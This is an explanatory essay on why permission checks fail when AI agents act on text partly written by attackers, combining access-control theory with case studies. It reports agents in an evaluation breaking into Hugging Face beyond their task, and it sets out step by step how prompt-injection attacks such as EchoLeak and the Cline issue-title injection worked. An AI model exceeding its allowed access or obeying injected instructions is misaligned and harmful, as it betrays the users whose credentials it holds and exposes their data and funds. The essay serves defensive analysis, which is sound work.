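# When an AI agent's instructions are partly an attacker's: why permission checks fail and what authorization must change

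## What is a principal, and what does a permission check assume about it?

An AI agent is a language model run in a software loop, where it reads text, chooses actions, and has other software carry them out with real credentials. People use agents to answer email, edit files, run code and book travel. In computer security, authorization means deciding whether to allow a request. Operating systems, databases and web services all do this in much the same way, by identifying which account a request came from and then looking up what that account may do.

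AI agents create a problem for this method. An agent works with its user's permissions but takes direction from nearly everything it reads, including email and web pages written by strangers. A stranger can plant an instruction in that text, an attack called prompt injection, and if the agent follows it, the resulting request still goes out under the user's name. Whether the permission check has then failed depends on what it establishes and what it assumes. Most of the relevant theory is between thirty and fifty-five years old.

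### The parts of an agent

The language model inside an agent takes in one stream of text and produces more text. The stream contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and the results of earlier actions. Some of the output consists of tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that name a tool and give values for its arguments, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email.

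The model never contacts the mail server directly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model receives tool definitions and emits a structured call, the host program executes the call, and the result may influence what the model does next. The host program holds the password or access token and attaches it to the call. The same review cites a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, with a growing share that act on the world.

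A single tool call can involve four different parties: the model that picked the action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials, and the service that receives the request. Surapani and colleagues see this separation as the point where agents strain classical access control. The service gets a well-formed request with a valid credential, much as it would from any other program.

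### Subject, operation and object

Access control theory breaks a request into a subject that makes it, an operation, and an object the operation acts on. In a request from Alice's account to delete the budget file, these are the account, deletion, and the file. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) puts the rules for such requests into a table called the access matrix. Each row represents a domain, Lampson's word for a context with its own set of powers, such as one user's session or one running program. Each column represents an object, and each cell lists the operations that the domain may perform on the object. In Lampson's worked example, domain 1 owns file 1, may read and write it, and has given domains 2 and 3 permission to read it. If domain 3 then tries to write to the file, the file-handling software checks the cell, finds no "write", and refuses.

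Most cells of an access matrix are empty in practice, so systems rarely store the whole table. Instead, they commonly store an access control list with each object, which records the parties that may use the object and what each may do with it.

To look up the right row, the system must know who sent the request. In Lampson's design, the system adds the sender's name to each message from its own knowledge, and the sender cannot change it. If a process named 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The receiver can rely on the first number, but it has no comparable assurance about the other three, which the sender may have chosen for any reason and at anyone's suggestion.

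*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which matter most for agents. Least privilege means that every program and every user should run with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, which Saltzer and Schroeder recommend mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", including during start-up and recovery. They were wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permissions might have changed since.

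They pictured the mechanism as a wall around each object, with a guard at its only door. The guard is usually called a reference monitor, a term that goes back to James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every request before it takes effect, and the requester cannot bypass or alter it. In an agent, the obvious place for one is between the model's output and the execution of the tool call. Surapani and colleagues center their whole review on that point, and they cite complete mediation to argue that a broad credential issued when the agent starts should not count as approval for everything the agent does afterwards.

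Saltzer and Schroeder also noted that complete mediation, the rule that a system must check every request, requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Identifying the source is authentication, which is separate from authorization. A correct password is evidence that Alice is at the keyboard, but it doesn't establish whether she may read the payroll file. Similarly, an agent can present a valid token and still lack the authority to take the requested action on this user's behalf for this task.

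### Two meanings of "principal"

The name on the access control list belongs to a principal. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as "the entity in a computer system to which authorizations are granted", which makes it "the unit of accountability" in that system. The definition deliberately does not mention people. One person may have two principals, one that can reach valuable data and another, for everyday work, that cannot. A committee may have a principal that no member can use alone.

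Inside the machine, a principal is a label. In Saltzer and Schroeder's description, a protected processor register holds the identifier of the principal accountable for the current computation. When the running program tries to write to memory, the processor sends this identifier with the request. The memory system looks up the identifier in the access control list and performs the write if the permissions listed there for it include writing. Because the identifier comes from the register, it accompanies every instruction the program executes from login to logout, regardless of who wrote the program or what led it to that instruction.

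Outside computing, the word has an older meaning: a principal is the person for whom someone else acts, as a house seller is the principal of an estate agent. Writing about AI assistants often uses it this way. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, applies the term to a user whose objectives, instructions, authority or resources the assistant is supposed to represent or act upon. The documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic rank developers, operators and users also concern principals in this sense, because they address whose wishes a model should follow when wishes conflict, rather than whose account a request came from.

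Some authors combine the two senses of "principal". Surapani and colleagues propose a "principal hierarchy" of five layers: the human user, the operator (the organisation that configures the agent and supplies its credentials), the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool endpoints. They define a principal as any entity whose authority, identity, policy obligations or accountability is relevant to a tool call. This definition is useful for tracing who passed authority to whom, but it is broad enough to make an email inbox a principal. A check on the principal is a check on a label, though a reader who moves between this literature and the older one can easily take it for a check on what the user wants. From here on, "principal" has only the security sense, and "the user" is the person an agent works for.

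### From a login to a permission

*A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) gives a logic for writing out, step by step, how a label on a request comes to stand for a person, so that each step can be inspected. The paper deals with networks, where a request may pass through several machines before it reaches the one that decides whether to allow it. The part of the logic needed here uses three expressions.

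- **A says s.** Principal A makes the statement s. The statement can be a fact ("this key belongs to Bob") or a command ("delete the file").
- **A speaks for B**, written A ⇒ B. Principal A is at least as powerful as B. The rule is that if A ⇒ B, then whenever A says s, B says s as well. It holds for every statement s.
- **A controls s.** This abbreviates "if A says s, then s". An entry for A on the access control list for s means exactly this. Where s is a command, arriving at s means that the server carries it out.

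The principals in this logic include cryptographic keys and communication channels as well as people and machines. If a message decrypts correctly with key K, the logic records that K "says" whatever the message contains. A companion paper, *Authentication in Distributed Systems* by Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, defines a simple principal as one that either has a name or is a communication channel. Treating a key or channel as a principal is useful because the "speaks for" relation can then connect it to a person.

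For example, suppose Alice (A) logs in at a workstation (W) with a smart card and gives it a command r to delete a file on a file server. Alice's key is K_A and the workstation's is K_W. A certification authority S, with key K_S, vouches for other parties' keys. The server already has the authority's key (K_S ⇒ S) and trusts the authority on who owns which key. It then reasons as follows.

1. The server reads a certificate about Alice's key: K_S says (K_A ⇒ A). Because K_S ⇒ S, it follows that S says (K_A ⇒ A). Because S controls statements of this kind, it follows that K_A ⇒ A. A second certificate yields K_W ⇒ W in the same way.
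2. At login, Alice's smart card signed a delegation: K_A says (W serves A), where "serves" means that W is a delegate for A. Because K_A ⇒ A, Alice says it. The server trusts Alice about her own delegates, so W serves A.
3. The workstation sends the command under its own key: K_W says (A says r). Because K_W ⇒ W, this becomes W says (A says r). So far the server has only a quotation. The workstation reports that Alice wants the file deleted.
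4. The quotation and the delegation together give (W for A) says r, where "W for A" is the compound principal "the workstation acting on Alice's behalf".
5. The access control list for r contains the entry "W for A", which means that (W for A) controls r. Hence r, and the server deletes the file.

In the paper's full login example, Alice and the workstation each act in a role, a restricted identity with fewer powers than the full one, which again applies least privilege. Alice delegates to the workstation jointly with a temporary key, and the workstation discards that key when she leaves, so an attacker who takes over the machine in the evening cannot use her morning's login. The workstation also opens a channel, Ch, to the server, and the server derives that Ch ⇒ (W for A). After that, the workstation sends requests over the channel without anyone repeating steps 1 to 4, and each request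 counts as coming from the workstation on Alice's behalf.

In the simplest form of delegation, according to Abadi and colleagues, Alice passes on all her rights, and the server grants the delegate anything it would grant Alice. An agent with full access to its user's account is in the same position as this delegate.

### What the derivation takes for granted

Each step above replaces one speaker with another, either a key with a person or a quotation with a delegated request. The replacements are sound only if the premises about keys are true, which is the assumption of correct attribution. If someone has copied the secret half of K_W, the server will follow the same steps to the same conclusion, but the conclusion will be wrong. Designers of these systems knew they were making this assumption and supported it with certificates, expiry times and keys that machines are designed to erase.

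The other assumption is in the words "for every statement s". Once the server has derived Ch ⇒ (W for A), it treats anything sent on the channel as a request on Alice's behalf. No premise in the proof concerns how the workstation arrived at r. When Abadi and colleagues state the access control problem in general form, they explicitly ignore the nature of s and treat it as an uninterpreted symbol. They mention that a delegate acting for A may do "some checking that s is reasonable" before passing it on, but they qualify this with "possibly", and the rules do not depend on it. Even "says" is weaker than it sounds. One axiom has every principal saying every theorem of the logic, including theorems nobody has thought of. Writing "A says r" attributes r to A without implying that A wanted it.

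For the server to serve Alice well, something outside the logic has to ensure that what arrives on her channel is what she wants. On a workstation in 1993, the link between the two was fairly clear, because Alice typed a command and a program she had chosen to run turned it into r. Saltzer and Schroeder had already noticed this link in their example of one user, Doe, sharing a file with another, Smith. Doe's program has to get the name "Smith" from somewhere. Doe might type it in while the program runs or write it into the program beforehand, but they say that either way it is crucial to have a secure path from Doe to the program that carries out the sharing. An agent's tool call also contains names, recipients and amounts, but the model takes them from text that the user only partly wrote. Among the risks already on record, Chen and colleagues include assistants built around one person treating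 a bystander's speech as that person's own input.

The classical writers on access control did allow for principals that misbehave. Lampson starts from the aim of keeping "one user's malice or error" from harming other users, and adds that the reasons are just as strong if "user" is replaced with "program". Saltzer and Schroeder say the biggest complication of a shared, remotely used system is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. Abadi and colleagues want a file server to be able to refuse a workstation known to be malicious, even if Alice has logged in there. This is one reason their access control lists can name "W for A", where a simpler list would name only Alice.

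A borrowed program can also work against the person running it. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that it can exercise all of the borrower's rights, so the borrower needs some faith in whoever supplied it. Saltzer and Schroeder proposed running the program in a separate domain with fewer rights, and Abadi and colleagues proposed that the machine adopt a weaker role before starting untrusted software. Both remedies assume that someone can tell a program is untrusted before it starts.

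The remaining assumption is that requests under a principal's name are its own, even if the principal is hostile, careless or incompetent. A clerk with permission to delete records can delete them out of spite, and a correct permission check will let him. The protection against him is that the log includes his name, which works only if the name belongs to whoever decided on the deletion.

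## How does an attacker come to control part of what an agent is told?

An agent chooses each tool call based on its context, which is all the text the model receives before making that call. Several people may have written parts of that text, and some of them may have no account on the system.

### What enters the context, and who can write there

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as choosing each action based on the user's prompt, its earlier actions and their results, and memory that persists between sessions. Its example is a cooking assistant that searches for recipes, asks the user to pick one, checks the pantry and orders what is missing. The recipes may come from strangers' blogs and the pantry list from the user's own database, but the model receives both in the same context. Agents working in groups also receive messages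 from one another.

| Part of the context | Who normally writes it | How an outsider can get text into it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | The organisation that configures the agent | The operator's software pastes outside text into them |
| User's task | The user | The user copies in text that someone else wrote |
| Memory | The agent, during earlier sessions | The agent saves something it read on a page or in a message |
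| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add to the mailbox or folder | Sending an email or sharing a file |
| Tool results | The service, and whoever supplies its content | Publishing a web page, a review or a comment |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer | Publishing a tool, or changing one that people already use |
| Messages from other agents | The other agent's model | Planting text where the other agent will read it |

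An attacker who types instructions into the chat box is using direct prompt injection. Most of the table concerns the indirect form, which *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) defines as placing instructions in external content that later enters the model's context. Text in memory affects the agent longest, because an outsider who gets one sentence saved there can affect tasks the user starts in later sessions.

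Siu and colleagues divide sources into authenticated ones, such as logged-in users and system processes, and unauthenticated ones, such as web pages and external files. Real inputs often mix the two. For example, a mail server can prove its identity to the agent, but that doesn't show who wrote each part of a message it stores.

### Why the model does not keep the parts separate

Older software has had a similar problem. A website might look up a customer by joining its own database command to whatever the visitor typed in a search box. If the visitor types a command in SQL, the language such databases use, the database runs it. This attack is called SQL injection. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the website sends the command and the visitor's text separately and the database never interprets the text as a command.

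*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (8 December 2025), argues that this repair has no equivalent for language models. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and it has no separate procedure for instructions. In the post's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV. If the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV asking for approval, the model bases its prediction on both that sentence and the recruiter's request.

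Developers can mark which part of the context is data and train models to give instructions priority over it. David C describes such methods as overlaying a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that does not contain one. They can make a model much less likely to obey a hidden sentence, but they cannot rule it out the way a database engine does with a parameterised query. He concludes that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was, though this is an expert's judgement, not a proof.

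The missing boundary also makes it hard to trace a decision to its source afterwards. A tool call has fields for the tool and its arguments, but none for the sentence that prompted it. Siu and colleagues define an ideal function that would identify the inputs containing the instructions an agent followed, but they say that in practice this has to be inferred from the neural network's execution. Asking the model instead is not safe, because a model already under an attacker's influence can produce a plausible justification for what it did (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *AttriGuard*).

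### Ana's invoices

Suppose Ana keeps the accounts of a small company and asks her AI assistant to pay this month's supplier invoices. The assistant can read her mailbox, open the ledger, send email and make payments from the company's account, all with Ana's credentials. An attacker has sent two of the messages in the mailbox. One is an invoice in the name of a regular supplier that lists a new bank account. The other contains an instruction to forward the ledger to an outside address.

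If the assistant acts on both messages, it pays a stranger and sends the ledger to an address Ana has never seen. The ledger email is an ordinary prompt injection. The invoice doesn't need to contain an instruction, because invoices normally include account numbers and suppliers do change banks. A human bookkeeper could be fooled by it too. Any description of what the attacker controls has to cover both messages, so it can't depend on spotting sentences that look like commands.

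### A test for partial control

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied the idea needed here, which they called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. They model a system as a machine that receives a sequence *w* of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it. Write wᵤ for what user *u* sees after the sequence, and p_G(w) for the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in G′,

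wᵤ = p_G(w)ᵤ

In other words, if you delete everything G did and run the machine again, nobody in G′ will see any difference. In their first example, if the commands for creating, writing, changing and deleting a file do not interfere with *u*, nobody can use those commands to alter what *u* reads from the file.

For an agent, the outsiders take the place of G, and the requests sent under the user's name take the place of what the other group sees. Let *t* stand for everything that Ana and the operator supply, *x* for the text that an outsider can write, and R(t, x) for the resulting requests, with the ledger, the bank balance and everything else held the same. The outsider has no influence if R(t, x) = R(t, x′) for every *t* and every pair of texts *x* and *x′*. Ana's principal is **partly controlled** if there is some task *t* and some pair of texts for which

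R(t, x) ≠ R(t, x′)

The control is partial because the requests still depend on *t*. Language models usually choose their output with some randomness, so two runs can differ even on identical input. To account for this, one can compare the probabilities of each request, or give both runs the same random seed, as *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) does in a formal model of agents.

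Under this definition, the sender of the ledger email controls part of what Ana's principal does if the assistant forwards the ledger when that email is in the mailbox and doesn't forward it otherwise. The sender of the invoice also has partial control, because the money would have gone elsewhere if the invoice had listed a different account number. In both cases, it doesn't matter whether the text was phrased as a command or whether the sender was honest. The definition also covers what could happen as well as what did, so Ana's principal is partly controlled even in a month when every message is genuine.

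He and colleagues run a version of this comparison while an agent is working. Before a tool call takes effect, they have the agent repeat the step with the outside content rewritten to keep the facts but weaken anything that might direct the agent. They keep the earlier history identical, since two harmless runs can diverge for unrelated reasons. If the call disappears or changes substantially, they treat the outside text as the likely cause of the call and block the call. This test suits Ana's ledger email well. The invoice is harder because its account number is the sort of fact that the rewriting is supposed to preserve.

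### How much the attacker controls

The degree of an attacker's partial control depends on what the attacker's text can change. At the lowest level, it can change only a fact in an answer, such as the total when Ana asks how much she owes. At the next level, the agent makes the tool call the user wanted but with an argument value the attacker chose, as when the payment goes to the new account. Above that, the agent makes a call the task never needed, such as forwarding the ledger. At the highest level, the attacker replaces the goal, and the agent plans its own steps towards something Ana never asked for.

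Researchers who test defences use similar distinctions. *CounterSteer* (2026) counts both a call to a tool the attacker chose and a legitimate call with the attacker's content in one argument as compromises, and ranks the first as more severe. It also tracks cases where injected text leaks into a call the attacker was not targeting, but does not count them as compromises. *The Claws in Plain Sight* includes a less visible effect, in which injected text changes how the model interprets the results of earlier calls.

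These grades measure how much of the decision the attacker supplies, not how much harm follows. Changing one account number could cost Ana's company more than a leaked ledger, and it can be harder to prevent. He and colleagues note that removing unneeded tools does nothing against an attack that uses only tools the task requires. Ana could prevent the assistant from emailing the ledger by withholding its permission to send email, but she can't withhold its permission to make payments if she wants it to pay invoices.

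Some evidence suggests that attackers find small changes easier to bring about. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared injected instructions that pursue a fixed target with ones that keep most of a legitimate answer and alter a detail. In their example, a user asks for a workshop announcement based on planning notes. An attacker might add a line to the notes telling the model to print a single word instead of the announcement, or a line moving the start from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m. The researchers tested seven models on language tasks from ten datasets and on two agent benchmarks, allowing three attack attempts per task. On the language tasks, attacks aimed at an incorrect detail succeeded more often than fixed-target attacks for every model, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. For one model that its developers had trained specifically to resist injection, the success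 rate was 3.2% for fixed-target attacks and 36.7% for attacks aimed at an incorrect detail.

Part of this gap may arise because Gong and colleagues wrote the attacks with a language model that had the user's request and an accepted answer, whereas a stranger writing to Ana would have to guess what she would ask. Still, the result shows that a low score against crude attacks is weak evidence of how an assistant will handle subtler ones. For example, an assistant that reliably ignores the ledger email might still get the account number wrong.

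### Influence the user wants

An agent that ignored everything outsiders write would satisfy noninterference, but Ana's assistant has to take amounts and account numbers from the invoices, and a supplier who sends a larger bill should receive a larger payment. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that tells anyone who asks for a meeting when its user is free. This violates noninterference because it discloses private information to strangers, but sharing that information is the assistant's whole purpose.

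Users sometimes give outsiders more say than this. He et al. describe a request to read a web page and then email Alice if the page is in English and Bob if it isn't. Whoever wrote the page can legitimately determine which of the two gets the email, but has no right to make the agent write to Carol. In the extreme case, a user may ask an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that other people can edit. An attacker can then make the agent take any action by adding it to the list, and the agent will be doing what the user asked. He et al. exclude such cases from what their defence tries to prevent.

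Dongol proposes to separate wanted from unwanted influence by comparing the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and controls, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is secure relative to the reference if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the reference wouldn't also have revealed. Suppose an attacker's email gets the calendar assistant to send its user's free hours. This is no additional leak, because an honest meeting request would have produced the same reply. If the email also gets the assistant to include a password reset code, the agent isn't secure by this definition, because no request would get that code from the reference.

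Dongol's criterion applies to leaked information, so it leaves out attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, such as a misdirected payment. Extending the same comparison to actions would catch the forwarded ledger but miss the false invoice, because an assistant that never obeyed a stranger's instruction would still read the account number off the invoice and pay it. Explaining what is wrong with that payment requires knowing whether Ana meant the invoice to determine where the money goes or only how much to pay, and she didn't specify which in her request.

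### Stolen passwords, hostile users and agents that overreach

If a thief has Ana's password, he sends requests himself, without the assistant. The system wrongly attributes them to Ana, and she can stop him by changing the password. With the ledger email, the attacker doesn't need her credentials because the assistant's software attaches them as usual. If Ana changes her password and reconnects the assistant, the next malicious email works just as well.

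If Ana herself sends the ledger to a competitor, she is a hostile user like the spiteful clerk, and the name in the log is the right one. If an injection makes the agent send it, the log contains the same name and action, but Ana may not know the agent sent it.

An agent can also exceed its task when there is no attacker, and then changing the outsiders' text would make no difference. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026) said in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the agents' main motive appeared to be understanding how the evaluation was scored.

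### Two documented cases

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's email, files and chats. Aim Labs, a security research group, found it and reported it to Microsoft. According to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could send it text by emailing an employee. The attack went roughly as follows.

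1. The attacker sends an email worded as advice to its human recipient, so that Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets it through. It covers many workplace topics, which makes Copilot more likely to retrieve it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about one of those topics. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material that the employee is entitled to read.
3. Following the email, the model includes in its answer an image link whose address contains sensitive information from the context.
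4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, and the information reaches the attacker's server by way of a Microsoft service that the browser was allowed to contact.

The agent used the employee's authority to follow an instruction from someone outside the company. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study of the attack, matches each step to the safeguard it got past. Displaying an answer sent the information out, so a reference monitor that checked only the model's tool calls could have missed the leak. Ravia says that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack, though Aim sells a product to block such attacks. EchoLeak was demonstrated on a real product, and Microsoft confirmed that it had affected no customers.

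In the other case, someone did use stolen credentials. Cline is an open-source coding assistant whose developers manage the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to the company's account in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the developers added an agent on 21 December 2025 to sort incoming issues, which are bug reports and requests that any GitHub user can submit. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude and could execute shell commands. The software put each issue's title straight into the agent's instructions, so anyone with a free GitHub account could write part of them.

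The sorting job had few permissions. It could read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. However, it shared temporary storage with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who got the agent to run a command could plant altered files in that storage, wait for the release job to load them, and take that job's publishing credentials. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and got no response. He made it public on 9 February, and the developers removed the agent within 30 minutes. When they replaced their credentials, they deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which remained the current version for about eight hours. The only change was that it also installed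 another program, which Rizwan describes as legitimate and harmless.

The intruder may have got in through the agent, but this is less certain than retellings of the case suggest. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), Khan reports that Claude ran the planted command in every test he made on a copy of the project. He also found signs of tampering in Cline's nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February. He calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows that an outside account, named to imitate GitHub's own automation, opened and closed a series of test issues in the days up to 31 January. This timing makes the agent a likely entry point but does not prove that the intruder used it.

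If that is how it happened, the agent followed a stranger's instruction using the Cline project's authority, with no employee involved at the time. The unauthorised release itself was an ordinary case of a stolen credential. Revoking the right token would have prevented the release, but would not have fixed the agent that probably exposed the token.

### Injections on the public web

These cases show what a determined attacker can do, but not how many people are trying. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) reports a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google's researchers first looked for phrases common in known injections. Most matches were harmless, often articles and research papers about prompt injection, so the researchers had the Gemini model judge the intent of each match and whether it was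 out of place on the page. People then reviewed the results.

Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text asking an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted to help readers by adding context to AI summaries, while others wanted assistants to recommend their business or stay away from their pages. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several sites with commands to delete the files on a visitor's computer. It judged most of these to be experiments or pranks and unlikely to work. The number of malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

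Google gives no absolute numbers, so the 32% could represent a handful of pages or thousands. A search that starts from known phrases will also tend to miss text like the EchoLeak email, which was worded to look like ordinary advice to a colleague. The archive leaves out most social media and contains no private mailboxes, where an attacker would have to put a message meant for Ana's assistant.

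## Why does a correct permission check let the attacker's request through?

When Ana's assistant forwards her ledger to a stranger, the mail server receives a properly formed request with a valid credential. It checks that Ana's account may send email, then sends the message. The server is configured correctly, and a more careful version of the same check would give the same answer because it would receive the same information.

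### Two runs, one request

Ana's assistant forwards her ledger to an outside auditor in two hypothetical runs. In run A, she has hired him and tells the assistant to send it. In run B, she hasn't hired him and has only asked the assistant to pay the month's invoices, but an email from him contains an instruction to forward the ledger to his address, and the assistant follows it.

1. A permission check takes a subject *s*, an operation *o* and an object *b*, and returns a decision f(s, o, b), either "allow" or "refuse".
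2. In run A, the subject is Ana's account, the operation is sending to the auditor's address, and the object is the ledger.
3. In run B, all three values are the same.
4. A function returns the same result for the same values, so the check either allows both requests or refuses both.
5. Ana wants the request in run A to succeed and the one in run B to fail. No choice of f, however detailed, does both.

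The company could stop run B by banning anyone from sending the ledger outside, but then Ana couldn't send it to an auditor she had hired. Giving the check more inputs helps only if they differ between the runs, and the time of day, the device and the wording of the message could all be the same. A system that flags unusual requests has the same difficulty, because in both runs the company has never written to this auditor.

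The argument covers only requests that Ana's permissions allow. It also doesn't show that every injection works, since the model may ignore the email. But once the model makes the request, a check on those three values can't detect the attack.

The runs differ earlier, because Ana asked for the ledger to be sent in one and not in the other, but the tool call doesn't carry that difference to the mail server. *ACLs Don't* (2009), a paper from HP Laboratories, similarly argues that access control lists can't produce correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals, because the information needed for the decision is lost as messages pass from one principal to the next.

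### The step that fails

The "speaks for" rules of Abadi and colleagues show where the loss happens. Ana corresponds to Alice, and Ana's assistant corresponds to the workstation that Alice made her delegate.

In run B, the keys are genuine, and so is the delegation, because Ana did connect the assistant to her mailbox. But the assistant in effect reports "Ana says: forward the ledger", which she never said. The derivation goes wrong at step 4, where the server combines this false report with the delegation. The rules allow this step because the delegation covers every statement the assistant might attribute to Ana, including ones she never made. Many agents omit the report and present the user's own token, so the server does not detect that an assistant took part.

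One proposed repair is to give the assistant its own identity. The access control list would then contain an entry for "the assistant on Ana's behalf", separate from Ana's. The company can give the assistant fewer permissions than Ana, and can tell from the log which of them sent a message. Many organisations lack such records. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

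The new identity doesn't separate the two runs, however, because the assistant sends the request in both. In each run, the subject changes from "Ana" to "the assistant on Ana's behalf". Surapani and colleagues explain that a credential can prove which program is running, or that the program holds a particular key, without proving that the model chose a tool for a purpose the user authorised. A fresh identity for each task would make the runs differ, but it would help only if somebody also listed what each task may do, and Ana's request to pay the invoices doesn't include such a list.

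### Hardy's compiler

The usual name for this family of problems comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short paper by Hardy, an operating-system designer. Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about events some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

The company's compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues had also set it up to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT in the same directory. To let the compiler write to STAT, they gave it a "home files license", a permission to write to files in its own directory.

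The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler held the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers several repairs:

- The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but people had good reasons to send output there.
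- It could refuse names in SYSX, but the code was older than the name "SYSX", and someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output in it.
- It could refuse BILL, but BILL wasn't the only sensitive file, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone granted the license. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Meanwhile, the rules for opening files kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

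Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources". It wrote statistics on the authority of its license, and it was supposed to write debugging output on the authority of the user who ran it, but it couldn't tell the operating system which authority it was using. The system's developers added a command for switching between the two, so that an attempt to open BILL on the user's authority would fail. They soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities, and that files weren't the only things that needed protecting. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a file and carries the right to use it.

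A switching command works for a compiler because each use of authority has its own place in the code. A programmer can find the line that writes debugging output and insert "use the invoker's authority" before it. But an agent's tool calls all come from one model reading one context. If Ana's assistant had to declare whom each call was for, that same model would make the declaration, and the email that led it to forward the ledger could also lead it to name Ana.

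Hardy's diagnosis also fits Ana's case less well than the popularity of his term suggests. The compiler had two sources of authority, while Ana's assistant uses only her permissions. Its instructions come from both Ana and the auditor, who has no permissions.

### When the requester lacks the permission

Siu and colleagues reserve the term "confused deputy" for cases like the compiler, in which an agent uses its own permission to access a resource at the command of a user who lacks that permission. In their example, an employee asks an assistant for everyone's salary. The employee couldn't get this from the personnel database directly, but the assistant has administrative access and runs the query. The fix is to check the employee's rights before running the query, regardless of the assistant's own rights.

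A failure of this kind affected Instagram in 2026. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, describes High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool that people locked out of their accounts could ask to email them a password reset link. The system didn't properly check that the email address belonged to the account, so a stranger who gave his own address received a reset link for somebody else's account. He could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

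According to Krebs on Security (2026), attackers defaced accounts including that of the Obama White House. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. In its letter, Meta describes its count of 37 users in Nebraska as an upper bound because some of the logins may have been the owners' own, so the total is probably an upper bound too. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gave a higher figure than the official filing.

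Meta turned the tool off the day it identified the attack and cancelled the outstanding links. It said that before bringing the tool back, it would make the system compare the email address with the account's existing information before starting any reset. In the letter, Meta doesn't mention any change to the language model. It maintains that the tool itself worked as intended and blames a bug in a separate piece of code. An ordinary web form without that comparison would have let the same strangers in.

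Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* treats the incident as a case of Hardy's problem. It suggests checking that the person in the chat has logged in as the account's owner, since nothing typed into the chat can change that. This is the right kind of check, but people use account recovery because they can't log in. Meta's repair suits them better. If the link goes only to an address already on file, opening it is some evidence that the person owns the account.

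### When the user has the permission but did not ask

With the same repair applied to run B, the system checks whether Ana, and not only her assistant, may send the ledger to the auditor. She may, so the message goes out. The same check would not have stopped EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, because the employee was allowed to read the internal material that Copilot retrieved.

Checking the auditor's rights would block the request, since he has none. But the system would first have to establish that he was behind the request, and the tool call doesn't identify him. Instagram's software didn't have this problem. Whoever was typing in the chat was making the request, so the software only had to check whether that person owned the account. With Ana's assistant, the person typing is Ana, and the system has identified her correctly.

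Some attacks have features of both cases. Surapani and colleagues describe one that starts with a user asking an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox:

1. One of the messages contains text asking for a payment.
2. The agent passes the payment to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read.
3. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays.
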